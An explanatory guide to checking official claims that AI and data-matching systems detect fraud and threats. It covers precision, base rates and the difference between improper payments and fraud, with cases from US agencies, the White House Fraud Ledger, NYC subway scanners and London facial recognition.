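# How to evaluate official claims that AI detects fraud, corruption and threats

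## What officials claim and the terms needed to judge it

Governments, police forces and companies use automated systems to search payments, benefit claims, faces and user accounts for signs of wrongdoing. Some of these systems do little more than compare two lists. Others use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The organisation that runs a system usually also announces how well it works, often without clearly separating suspicions from proven offences. Telling them apart takes some arithmetic and some law, whether the system uses AI or simply compares lists.

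A flag is a mark that a system places on a case to show that the case may involve wrongdoing, but the flag alone does not establish that any wrongdoing occurred.

### Common forms of claim

Many announcements report how many cases a system flagged. The US Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, from July 2026, reported that officials had screened over 885 million federal payments and identified about 4,900, worth some $99 million, as associated with dead payees. They matched payments against death records, without a trained model. The Treasury then returned the flagged payments for review to the agencies that had ordered them. Death records can be wrong, so nobody can say how many of the 4,900 were mistakes until those reviews finish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless treated the flagged amount as savings, saying "we've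 saved about $100 million", according to KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals*.

Counts of arrests or bans measure what officials did after a system flagged someone. London's police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. An arrest is closer to an outcome than an alert is, but it is still not a conviction. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts over 1,400 arrests since it began using the technology and more than 1,000 people charged or cautioned. The others are not necessarily innocent, as some cases may still have been open. There is a similar gap between suspensions and bans.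 The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, suspended payments to 249 providers and suppliers in 2025 through its fraud operations centre and later revoked the billing privileges of 127 of them, and a headline could use either number.

The most quotable claims are about money "saved". In August 2026, CMS (2026) announced in a headline that it had prevented $1.6 billion in "fraudulent" laboratory payments. In the first sentence below the headline, CMS called the same money "potentially improper", which is a much weaker description. The total also combines money CMS has recouped with money it expects never to pay out.

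Officials usually state accuracy as a percentage or a rate. For the Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among more than 470,000 people who walked past the cameras, or about 0.0002%. This low figure is a share of everyone who walked past, almost none of whom the police were looking for.

Officials also cite single striking cases. CMS described one person who had enrolled 14 laboratories in Medicare and billed more than $24 million, although investigators found none of the 14 operational. If that description is accurate, the agency stopped a brazen scheme, but the case gives no information about the other laboratories that the same analysis flagged or the schemes it missed.

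### How a system comes to flag a case

Data matching is the oldest method and is still very common. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a review by the body that audits British public spending, defines it as linking several datasets to verify information or detect anomalies. For example, Britain's Department for Education pays training providers for apprentices, who must have a job, so it compares its apprenticeship records with the tax authority's payroll data. It has checked over 250,000 new apprenticeships this way since August 2024. Payroll data did not confirm about 7% of them, and the department is still planning the work to find out whether the cause is fraud, error or differences in how the two databases record the same person.

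With a fixed rule, a person decides in advance what should count as suspicious. For example, GAO's *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026) lists a rule that flags any provider that bills for more than 24 hours of care in a single day. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.) Anyone can see why such a rule flagged a provider, but it catches only what its writer thought of.

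Anomaly detection learns or calculates what is normal and flags departures from it, so it needs no description of the offence. It might flag a sudden spike in billing, or a doctor whose claims differ from those of others in the same specialty. This suits schemes that move fast. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients never received, in extreme volumes over a short period. But billing can also spike for innocent reasons, such as seasonal illness. The contractors who investigate Medicare fraud told GAO that this is partly why they ask medical coders and health professionals to help design their models.

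The last type is a model trained on past cases. One software company showed the National Audit Office a tool that had learned from earlier procurement frauds and looked for similar patterns in new bids. Such a model can combine many weak signals that no one would think to write down as a rule, but it learns what wrongdoing looks like only from the cases investigators managed to find. A trained model may also look for something other than fraud. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) reported that New Zealand's accident insurer had trained one to scan medical notes, imaging and transcripts of conversations with clients, and that staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged claims since June. Those flags concern whether an injured person still qualifies for weekly compensation, and a person can stop qualifying by recovering sooner than expected, without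 having cheated anyone.

Most large operations mix these methods, so the phrase "AI found it" is hard to interpret. CMS credited its laboratory savings to "advanced analytics", including AI and machine learning. According to GAO, only some of the agency's fraud models use machine learning, and those work alongside rules, peer comparisons and maps of where providers and patients are.

Many systems give each case a risk score, a number meant to express how likely the case is to involve wrongdoing, and flag every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80. Lowering it to 60 will catch some wrongdoing the system previously missed, but it will also flag more innocent people. Software cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how many investigators there are and how much harm a wrong flag does.

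What happens after a flag also varies. Medicare's contractors use the scores to decide which providers to look at first, then interview patients, visit premises and read medical records. CMS officials have said they lack the authority to deny an individual claim based on data analytics alone.

### The arithmetic of an invented agency

A hypothetical example makes the basic measures easier to understand. An agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 10,000 are wrongful, meaning that a full and fair investigation would find wrongdoing. Its system sorts all the claims as follows.

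| | Wrongful claims | Legitimate claims | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases that involve wrongdoing, here 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of wrongful cases that the system flags, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that involve wrongdoing. The system flags 57,500 claims and 8,000 of those are wrongful, so its precision is 13.9%, or about one in seven. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, here 49,500 out of 990,000, or 5%.

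It is very easy to hear "a 5% false positive rate" and conclude that 5% of the flags are wrong. In this agency 86.1% of the flags are wrong. Both percentages start from the same 49,500 legitimate claims, but the first divides them by all legitimate claims and the second by all flagged claims, a far smaller number. (Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the system's recall and false positive rate stay put.)

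Accuracy, in its technical sense, is the share of all cases that a system sorts correctly. The agency's system gets 8,000 wrongful claims and 940,500 legitimate ones right, so its accuracy is 94.85%. A system that flagged nobody would be wrong about all 10,000 wrongful claims and right about all 990,000 legitimate ones. Its accuracy would be 99%, higher than the real system's, even though it caught nothing. Where wrongdoing is rare, an accuracy percentage on its own is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a system works.

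The agency's press office could truthfully announce that the system is almost 95% accurate, that it catches four out of five wrongful claims, or that it leaves 95% of honest claimants alone. Readers could not tell from any of these statements that six out of seven people the system flags have done nothing wrong. A real agency does not have the full table. It knows how many cases the system flagged, and it can learn how many of those were wrongful if it investigates them properly. But it cannot tell how many of the remaining cases were wrongful (2,000 here) and how many were honest (940,500) unless someone also checks cases that the system passed.

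The same measures help with the Croydon figures. One false alert among 470,000 passers-by is roughly the false positive rate. Precision appears high, at least for recognising faces, since the police made 173 arrests and reported only one false alert. Recall is unknown because the Metropolitan Police did not report how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. A low overall error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. The force's cameras produced ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, and BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* records that eight of the ten people were black. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but they are a reason to ask for a breakdown of errors by race.

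### Anomaly, flag, improper payment, fraud

In practice, someone has to decide whether a claim is "wrongful", and who decides depends on the accusation. The table presents the answer for each claim as a settled fact.

Suppose a clinic's billing doubles in a month. This is an anomaly, a pattern in the data that differs from what is expected. If the clinic's risk score passes the threshold, the system flags it. A reviewer asks for the patient records, finds that several are missing and classifies the payments for those bills as improper payments, meaning that Medicare should not have made them. The clinic may have lost the records, or it may never have treated the patients. A court can find fraud only in the second case, and only if the clinic knew that its bills were false.

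GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* (2023) clearly distinguishes the two terms. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and agency officials can decide that themselves. Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, and only a court or another adjudicative system can determine it. All fraudulent payments are improper, but many improper payments involve no fraud. Some are underpayments. Others are counted because the agency lacks the paperwork to tell whether they were proper, and these made up about $20.3 billion of the $247 billion that federal agencies estimated for fiscal year 2022. The estimate for fiscal year 2025 was about $186 billion (GAO 2026), and an official would be wrong to present that sum as money lost to fraud.

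The legal standard for "fraud" also varies. Tillipman (2026), in *Testimony of Jessica Tillipman*, told a congressional subcommittee that a conviction for health care fraud requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully. The False Claims Act, a civil law that lets the US government recover money, also covers reckless disregard of the truth, though not honest mistakes. An agency can exclude a provider from a programme without a conviction. A "confirmed" case is properly a flagged case in which a review, an appeal or a court found wrongdoing. The standard of proof differs among them, so it matters who confirmed the cases an official cites. The White House budget office asks agencies to report as "confirmed fraud" only what a court has adjudicated.

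Officials do not always keep to these distinctions. In February 2025 President Trump and Elon Musk said they had uncovered fraud in federal spending. Sherman and Cranford (2025), in *Trump, Musk claim government 'fraud' without showing proof*, asked the White House for evidence and received a list of cancelled contracts and subscriptions, along with GAO's estimate that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. That estimate suggests that there is a great deal of fraud to find, but it does not show that any particular contract is fraudulent. Robert Westbrooks, a former federal oversight official, reviewed the list and saw no evidence of an intent to deceive. He said that anyone who looks at spending data will see anomalies that "warrant review".

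### Why operators report their successes

The people who run a detection system have reasons to talk about what it catches. They need to justify its budget, and GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) recommends calculating savings partly because the results help to do so. They also see flags at once, whereas a court case takes years and a missed fraud may never come to light. Incentives can strengthen this focus on catches. GAO warns that when an agency ties pay or budgets to one fraud measure, staff may try to improve that number at the expense of the programme, for instance by closing as many investigations as possible instead of preventing fraud.

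None of this makes a claim false. The operator is often the only body with the data, and some operators' figures have held up under outside review. CMS introduced its Fraud Prevention System in 2011. According to GAO, the health department's inspector general, an internal but independent watchdog, later certified the amounts that CMS attributed to the system in three annual reports to Congress. The inspector general also recommended improvements to how CMS calculated those amounts, which CMS adopted.

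## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

Most announcements about fraud detection leave out information a checker needs, such as how many cases the system screened or whether anyone reviewed the ones it flagged. The first step is to restate the claim as a sentence that evidence could show to be false, using only what the official published. Seven questions help with this, and their order matters because, for example, a checker can't calculate a rate before defining a case.

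### The questions in order

1. What is the number a count of? It may be a count of people, claims, loans, payments or dollars, and officials can slip from one to another. The Small Business Administration, a US agency that ran two large pandemic loan programmes, announced in April 2026 that it had referred 562,000 loans to the Treasury for collection, according to SBA (2026). The White House later described the same referral as 562,000 borrowers, as The Center Square reported. One business could hold more than one loan, so the two counts need not match. Without a clear unit, nobody can compare the figure with any other, and one offender may appear in it several times.

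2. What counts as wrongdoing? "Fraud", "improper payment" and "suspected fraud" are very different accusations. If an official gives no definition, or uses two terms for the same money, the claim supports only the weaker one.

3. How far have the cases got? A system may only have flagged them. Staff may have reviewed them, an investigation or a court may have confirmed wrongdoing, and the accused may have appealed and lost. If the official gives no stage, it is safest to assume that the cases are flags. For the invented agency, this is the difference between 57,500 claims and 8,000.

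4. Out of how many? Two totals matter here, the number of cases screened and the number flagged. Without these totals, a count of catches cannot become a rate, and a very selective system looks the same as one that flags almost everybody.

5. Over what period? The wrongdoing, its discovery and the agency's response may have happened years apart. If the dates are missing, an old discovery can pass for a new one, and a yearly rate can pass for a total.

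6. What part did AI play? It may have chosen the cases, sorted a list that fixed rules had already produced, or summarised documents for an investigator. If the official does not say, the credit belongs to the whole operation, including its staff and its older software. (Even a clear answer leaves open whether AI did better than the older methods, which takes a separate comparison.)

7. Who did the counting? It is usually the operator. If nobody else has checked the method, the figure is the operator's own estimate, which may still be right. Britain has tried to deal with this problem. Its Public Sector Fraud Authority makes public bodies report every quarter how much fraud they detect, prevent and recover, and then, according to GAO, convenes an expert panel to assess whether they did the calculation correctly.

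Whoever restates a claim should note any missing answer instead of guessing it. A missing answer limits what the claim can support, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

### The White House Fraud Ledger

In March 2026 the White House formed a Task Force to Eliminate Fraud under Vice President JD Vance, and in August it opened a website to publicise the results. The White House's *The Fraud Ledger* (2026) has three headline figures, each the sum of amounts that federal agencies reported about themselves. The definitions of these figures mention "data analysis" but not AI, although the same questions apply to them.

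| Column | White House definition | At launch, August 2026 | Mid-September | Early December |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncovered | Estimated fraud that agencies identified through data analysis since January 2025 | $229.9bn | $245.7bn | $260.7bn |
| Stopped | Dollars saved per year through administrative actions, such as suspending providers | $56.4bn | $62.9bn | $72bn |
| Enforced | Dollars recovered through indictments, settlements and civil penalties since January 2025 | $55.5bn | $59.1bn | $58.9bn |

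The launch figures come from The Center Square, and the September figures come from *The White House’s New Fraud Ledger Doesn’t Add Up* (GovIntegrity, 2026). The latest figures come from *The Fraud Ledger's Favorite Verb Is Recovered* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), an article on a little-known website that draws heavily on other outlets' reporting.

Adding the three columns together, which gives $391.6 billion for the December figures, would be a mistake. "Stopped" is measured in dollars per year, whereas the other two are running totals since January 2025. The columns can also overlap, because an agency that estimates a clinic's fraud, suspends the clinic and later wins a settlement could enter the same scheme three times.

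More than half of the "uncovered" money at launch came from SBA, which reported $122.9 billion. GovIntegrity tried to reproduce this figure from public documents and could not. SBA's inspector general had already estimated in June 2023 that fraudsters might have taken more than $200 billion from the pandemic loan programmes, although an official said at the time that the estimate had serious flaws and was far too high (Lardner and McDermott, 2023, *SBA watchdog estimates over $200 billion of COVID relief fraud*). The $122.9 billion might be newly discovered fraud, a fresh analysis of the same loans, or a subset of loans that already carried warning signs. GovIntegrity accepts that the figure may be defensible, but for now nobody outside the government can tell what it covers or when anyone first identified the money.

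SBA's "enforced" figure of $22.6 billion is easier to trace, because $22.2 billion of it appears to be the loans that the agency referred to the Treasury in April. The White House defines "enforced" as money recovered, but an agency that refers a loan is only asking the Treasury to start collecting. *White House Launches Fraud Website To Highlight Successes Of Task Force*, Olohan's article from the day of the launch, gives a looser definition that covers money "related to" indictments and settlements. In its own announcement, which is much clearer than the ledger, SBA describes the fraud as suspected and acknowledges that it had flagged the loans under the previous administration. It also states that the inspector general had investigated fewer than 1,000 of the borrowers, or less than 0.2% of them.

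One precedent for how much of this money might come back is a batch of similar loans, worth about $20 billion, that the previous administration sent to the Treasury in March 2024. SBA recovered only slightly more than $1 billion that fiscal year, according to Bureaucracy Times, which credits the finding to the New York Times. Collection can go on for years, so the final amount may be higher.

Some of the ledger's other entries involve money that nobody has yet shown was lost to fraud. The "top ten" actions begin with deferrals of more than $2 billion in Medicaid payments to California and $500 million to Minnesota. States run Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government helps to fund it. Andy Schneider of Georgetown University, a former senior Medicaid official, explained that in a deferral CMS withholds federal money while it decides whether a state's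 claims are allowable.

The list also includes halting $60 million a year for New York's Medicaid fraud control unit and $2 million for Hawaii's, which the administration said had performed poorly. That money paid for fraud investigators. New York's unit has recovered more than $627 million since 2019, according to Raw Story's *'Bamboozled'* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Washington Sun. Cutting the unit's funding reduces federal spending, but it is hard to see how it stops fraud.

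The ledger's chronological list has the same confusion of stages. GovIntegrity found that individual entries with a dollar amount are labeled "flagged / recovered". The site also reports that prosecutors charged 109 defendants over $5.4 billion in "intended loss". Intended loss is a normal measure in criminal cases, but it measures what the defendants allegedly tried to take, not how much the government got back.

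Vance also gave the wrong period, or at least a different one. He said that officials had found $250 billion in fraud "just since the president made me the fraud czar" (quoted in Political Wire's *White House Claim of $250 Billion in Fraud Questionable*, 2026), but the ledger's total starts in January 2025, more than a year before the task force existed. Another of the top ten actions is the capture of four fugitives. Raw Story notes that prosecutors had charged three of them in 2019 and 2024, so those cases were detected before the ledger's period began, though the captures may well be recent.

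*GSA says it’s uncovered ‘record-setting’ $13B in suspected procurement fraud* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late August the White House added estimates from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. In its own announcement, GSA put suspected fraud by contractors since March at more than $13 billion. It had drawn on contracting data, public reporting and inspector general enforcement information, so other people had presumably found some of this fraud first. MeriTalk pointed out that GSA did not name the contractors, give the number of cases or explain its calculation.

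Breitbart News published a few examples that it said GSA had supplied. Washington Technology's *GSA claims $13 billion in suspected fraud* (2026) reports that they all predate the task force and involve about $117 million in alleged fraud, which the companies settled for $29 million. The alleged amount is less than 1% of the $13 billion. The rest could be real, since investigations take time, but outsiders cannot check it from the announcement.

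The White House has defended the ledger in two ways. A senior official told the Washington Sun that fraud experts in the task force had produced the methodology and shared it with the agencies, although the administration would not disclose how it had calculated the numbers. According to Bureaucracy Times, an official also told the New York Times that itemising the totals could compromise current investigations. This is a fair reason to withhold suspects' names, but not the method, the dates or a split between estimates, referrals and money collected, which would not identify anyone.

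Linda Miller, a former GAO official who heads the Program Integrity Alliance, called the ledger "primarily a piece of propaganda". GovIntegrity, whose analysis Bureaucracy Times attributes to the Alliance, would prefer the government to keep the ledger and publish the source of every significant figure. That seems the better course, because the SBA referral, for example, was a real and very large action, and an accurate label would have been enough to make the claim checkable.

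### The Treasury's $4 billion

The Treasury's best-known AI claim is easier to restate because the department published a breakdown. In October 2024 it announced that it had prevented and recovered more than $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), up from $652.7 million the year before. Most readers probably came away with the impression given by Government Executive's headline, *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments*.

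The $4 billion has four parts. The Treasury said it prevented $2.5 billion in payments by "identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions", $500 million through risk-based screening and $180 million through a more efficient payment schedule. The remaining $1 billion, about 24% of the total, was recovered from cheque fraud and is the only part the department tied to machine learning. The Hill's *Treasury Department uses AI to recover $1 billion in fraud* had the more accurate headline.

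AI may also have contributed to the other parts. A Treasury spokesperson told reporters that the office responsible used machine learning to examine large amounts of data and flag possible schemes, but the department declined to give examples, citing the nature of the schemes. A fixed rule can also pick out high-risk transactions, and a better payment schedule may need no AI. As for "recover billions", the Treasury recovered about $1 billion, and the other $3.2 billion is payments it says it prevented. The total also includes honest mistakes, some of them the government's own.

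The comparison with $652.7 million implies that results improved more than sixfold in a year. The Treasury attributed the increase partly to expanding its services for "new and existing customers", as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Treasury*. An office that screens more payments will stop more bad ones even if its methods stay the same. In late 2023, the Treasury had also gained access to the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths, which helps agencies catch payments to dead people by simple matching.

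The AI part of the claim has a closer baseline. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* covers fiscal year 2023 and the same kind of cheque fraud, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Enhanced fraud detection process using machine learning recovers $375M* confirms that "AI" here meant machine learning. Recoveries linked to AI therefore rose from $375 million to about $1 billion, a factor of 2.7. That is a substantial rise, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the increase in the overall total. Some of it may also reflect an increase in fraud, since the Treasury Department reported that cheque fraud had risen by 385% nationwide since the pandemic.

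The older figures do not fit together well either. The Treasury told Government Executive that the $652.7 million included $154.9 million in prevented payments and $346.2 million in recovered ones, which leaves about $152 million unexplained. It had also said that it recovered $375 million with AI in 2023, but it later put that year's recoveries of improper payments at only $346.2 million. Different definitions or cut-off dates might explain these discrepancies, but until someone explains them, the sixfold increase is weak evidence.

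GAO repeated the $4 billion in its January 2026 guide to evaluating anti-fraud work, as an amount that the Treasury "reported saving" with enhanced controls such as better data analytics. GAO used the figure as an example and did not audit it there, so the repetition adds no independent support. On the published evidence, the claim is that, by its own count, the Treasury recovered about $1 billion from cheque fraud in fiscal 2024 with a process that used machine learning, and prevented about $3.2 billion in other fraudulent or mistaken payments by methods that it described only in outline.

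### Checking a figure by division

A clear claim can still contain a wrong number. One quick test is to divide the total amount claimed by the number of cases and ask whether a single case could plausibly be worth that much.

SBA's referral passes this test because $22.2 billion divided by 562,000 loans is about $39,500 per loan, a believable sum for a small business to have borrowed. That is also the same order of magnitude as the figure for California, where SBA suspended 111,620 borrowers over $8.6 billion in suspected fraud, or about $77,000 each. If someone had mistyped $22.2 billion as $22.2 trillion, the result would have been almost $40 million per loan, an obvious mistake. Passing the test shows only that the two numbers are compatible, and all the loans could still be legitimate.

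Sometimes the result is plausible but still raises a question. The 4,900 or so payments to dead people that the Treasury reported in July 2026 were worth about $99 million, or roughly $20,000 each. In fiscal 2024 the department made 1.4 billion payments worth $6.9 trillion, an average of about $4,900. The flagged payments were therefore about four times as large on average. A few very large payments may make up most of the $99 million, in which case a handful of mistaken flags could change the total a great deal. Asking the Treasury for the median payment would help to check this.

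The Fraud Ledger describes a similar case. The White House reported that the task force had permanently barred 735 shops from accepting food stamps, the US benefit for buying groceries, and that this saved $141.7 million a year. That is about $193,000 a year per shop. A small grocer could easily take that much in food stamps, so the estimate may be the shops' total food stamp sales. If so, it overstates the saving, because customers who still receive food stamps can spend them at another shop.

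A claimed percentage can also be checked by multiplying it out into an expected count. In 2025 Vance and other officials claimed that 40% of calls to the Social Security Administration were fraudulent. The agency then introduced anti-fraud checks, which found two potentially fraudulent calls among more than 110,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *As Trump administration cries ‘fraud,’ experts worry it does more harm*. At 40%, about 44,000 of those calls would have been fraudulent. The checks surely missed some fraud, but it is very hard to believe they missed nearly all of it.

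GSA's $13 billion cannot be tested this way because the agency gave no number of cases to divide by. A total given alone can only be compared with an outside estimate of the whole problem. By that comparison, the ledger's $260.7 billion is not too large to be true, since GAO estimates annual federal fraud losses at $233 billion to $521 billion. The objections to the ledger's total are its missing method and mixed categories.

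### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose an agency announces that "AI uncovered 57,500 cases of fraud". A testable version would be: "In 2025, the agency's risk-scoring model flagged 57,500 of the 1,000,000 claims it screened. Outside investigators reviewed every flagged claim and found wrongdoing in 8,000, before any appeals." An auditor could check this by recounting the flags or reopening some of the 8,000 cases. If nobody has reviewed the flagged claims yet, the statement can include only the numbers screened and flagged.

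## Working out how many flags will be wrong

An agency can estimate what share of its flags are right without reviewing any of them, if it knows the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. That share is often much lower than people expect, because innocent cases usually far outnumber wrongful ones.

### From counts to a formula

The invented agency's system flags 80% of the 10,000 wrongful claims and 5% of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Of its 57,500 flags, 8,000 are right and 49,500 are wrong, a precision of 13.9%.

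The number of claims makes no difference to this percentage, so letters can replace the counts. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, each written as a fraction (1% is 0.01). Flagged wrongful claims make up rb of all claims. Legitimate claims make up 1 − b of the total, so flagged legitimate claims make up f(1 − b). Dividing the flagged wrongful claims by everything flagged gives:

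precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For the agency this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.139 again. The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, which links two easily confused probabilities, the chance that a wrongful claim gets flagged (80% here) and the chance that a flagged claim is wrongful (13.9% here).

Suppose now that the agency keeps the same system but the amount of wrongdoing changes.

| Base rate | Wrongful claims flagged | Legitimate claims flagged | Precision |
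|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |

A software company that tested its product on claims of which one in ten was wrongful could honestly report that 64% of its flags were right. If an agency where one claim in 1,000 is wrongful bought the same product, more than 98% of the flags could be wrong even if the product worked as designed.

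For half the flags to be right, the system must flag as many wrongful claims as legitimate ones, so rb must equal f(1 − b). At a 1% base rate and 80% recall, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. Better recall helps far less. A system that caught all 10,000 wrongful claims but kept its 5% false positive rate would still have a precision of only 16.8%. As a rough rule, where wrongdoing is rare, most flags will be wrong unless the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

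### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A well-known example of this arithmetic comes from the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen laboratory staff for spies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council, calculates the results of screening a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, at two thresholds.

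| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The council assumed an "accuracy index" of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was generous, since it expected polygraphs to do worse in the field. Even so, at the lower threshold investigators would have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who fail. The higher threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but most of the spies pass and about 95% of those who fail are loyal. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in employee screening.

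The National Research Council stressed that its conclusions about the polygraph apply to any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy, which would include an AI system. It also calculated the results for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and found that between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. When one person in 1,000 is guilty rather than one in two, about 1,000 times as many innocent people are accused for each guilty person caught. The base rate mattered more than either the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold, so showing that a method works on suspects doesn't show that it will work on a whole workforce.

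Computer security has the same problem in a more extreme form. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so only 20 records in a million are signs of an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If its recall drops to 70%, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. But if it catches every intrusion and its false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, which sounds low, only about 2% are. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit such systems. The exact figures depend on his assumptions about how often attacks happen, for which he had little data, but the conclusion would hold under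 quite large changes to them.

### Social Security's telephone checks

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began using a tool to check benefit claims made by telephone. The agency said the tool analyses patterns and anomalies in a person's account (Social Security Administration, 2025). Anyone whose account looked irregular would have to prove their identity in person.

Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) cites an internal document obtained by reporters. The agency checked more than 110,000 claims, flagged less than 1% of them (fewer than about 1,100), and judged only two probably fraudulent. If both were fraudulent, the tool's precision was 0.2% if it flagged 1,000 claims and 1% if it flagged 200.

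The checks do not show how much fraud the tool missed, and some fraudsters may have stopped phoning once the agency announced it. However, if the two suspicious claims were close to the full total, the base rate was around one in 55,000. No screening tool with a false positive rate near 1% could do well with a base rate that low. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 110 honest people to find two suspects.

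The officials who claimed that 40% of calls were fraudulent seem to have confused a share of frauds with a share of calls. The agency itself said that 40% of its direct deposit fraud, in which someone diverts another person's benefits to a different bank account, is associated with phone calls. If there were 100 such frauds in a year, 40 of them involving one call each, and the agency received a million calls, 0.004% of the calls would be fraudulent. The telephone checks covered new benefit claims, not changes to bank details, so they don't test the agency's statement directly.

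The agency held the claims for three days while the tool ran, which delayed honest claimants even if the tool didn't flag them. Retirement claims took 25% longer to process. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the agency then dropped the hold.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

New York City tested Evolv's AI-powered weapon scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. The police carried out 2,749 scans over 30 days. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police reported 118 false positives, "a rate of 4.29%". The scanners also found 12 knives but no guns.

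An article published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, used the same data and gave a "false positive rate of 90%". Its author divided the 118 false alarms by the roughly 130 alarms, whereas the police divided them by all the scans. The police figure, 4.29%, is close to the false positive rate in the usual sense, and the 90% is the share of alarms that were wrong. A passenger deciding whether to walk through the scanner would want the 4.29%, and an officer deciding how to approach someone who had set it off would want the 90%.

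Precision was therefore about 9% if every knife counts as a success. Newsday reported that the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or just tools such as pocket knives, so precision may have been lower. If the purpose was to find guns, all of the alarms were false.

This does not prove that the scanners cannot detect guns, because perhaps nobody carried one through them. The trial was voluntary, and Sommerfeldt's *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* points out that riders could refuse a scan and enter at another turnstile. Anyone with a gun had an obvious reason to do that, which would make the base rate lower among those scanned than among all passengers. The police did not report how many people refused or how many officers the scanners needed, so the trial gives little idea of what a compulsory version would achieve or cost.

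### Errors per face and errors per alert

Live facial recognition, by contrast, can have a false positive rate low enough to overcome a very low base rate. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments in London between 6 January and 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 alerts that officers confirmed were false. That is about one false alert for every 270,000 faces (0.0004%), or one in every 170 alerts (0.6%).

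The share of alerts that are false is more than a thousand times higher than the false positive rate per face, but it is still low. At least 2,800 of the 4.65 million faces, or about one in 1,600, seem to have belonged to people on the watchlist, and the false positive rate is more than 150 times smaller than this base rate. The log also contains roughly 60 alerts that officers did not confirm either way or that are unclassified. Even if all of them were wrong, the share of false alerts would be under 3%.

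Carter (2026) reported in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026. The trial produced one alert, which was wrong, and no arrests. Its rate of false alerts per face was practically the same as in the Metropolitan Police's Croydon pilot, which had one among 470,000 faces. But the Croydon pilot also produced 173 arrests, so nearly all of its alerts were right.

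The rail force's explanation, reported in EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, is that it deliberately limited the search to serious offenders. A short watchlist lowers the base rate because fewer people walking past are on it. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists, by comparison, typically held 17,000 to 18,700 people. A single alert is too little evidence to estimate the rail system's precision. But the trial cost £320,786 and the force has extended it, so it is fair to ask how many correct alerts the force expects.

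Senior officers generally quote errors per face. After the Metropolitan Police won a court case over its facial recognition cameras in 2026, its commissioner said that more than three million faces had passed them in the previous year and only 12 had set off false alerts, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Police in Western Australia also quoted errors per face after a five-month trial. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says they scanned 1,380,882 faces, had nine incorrect alerts and announced an error rate of 0.00065%, which Civil Liberties Australia disputes. Mistakes look more frequent when compared with arrests. The Western Australian trial had one for every 14 of its 122 arrests, and the London log shows one for every 88 of about 1,500 arrests.

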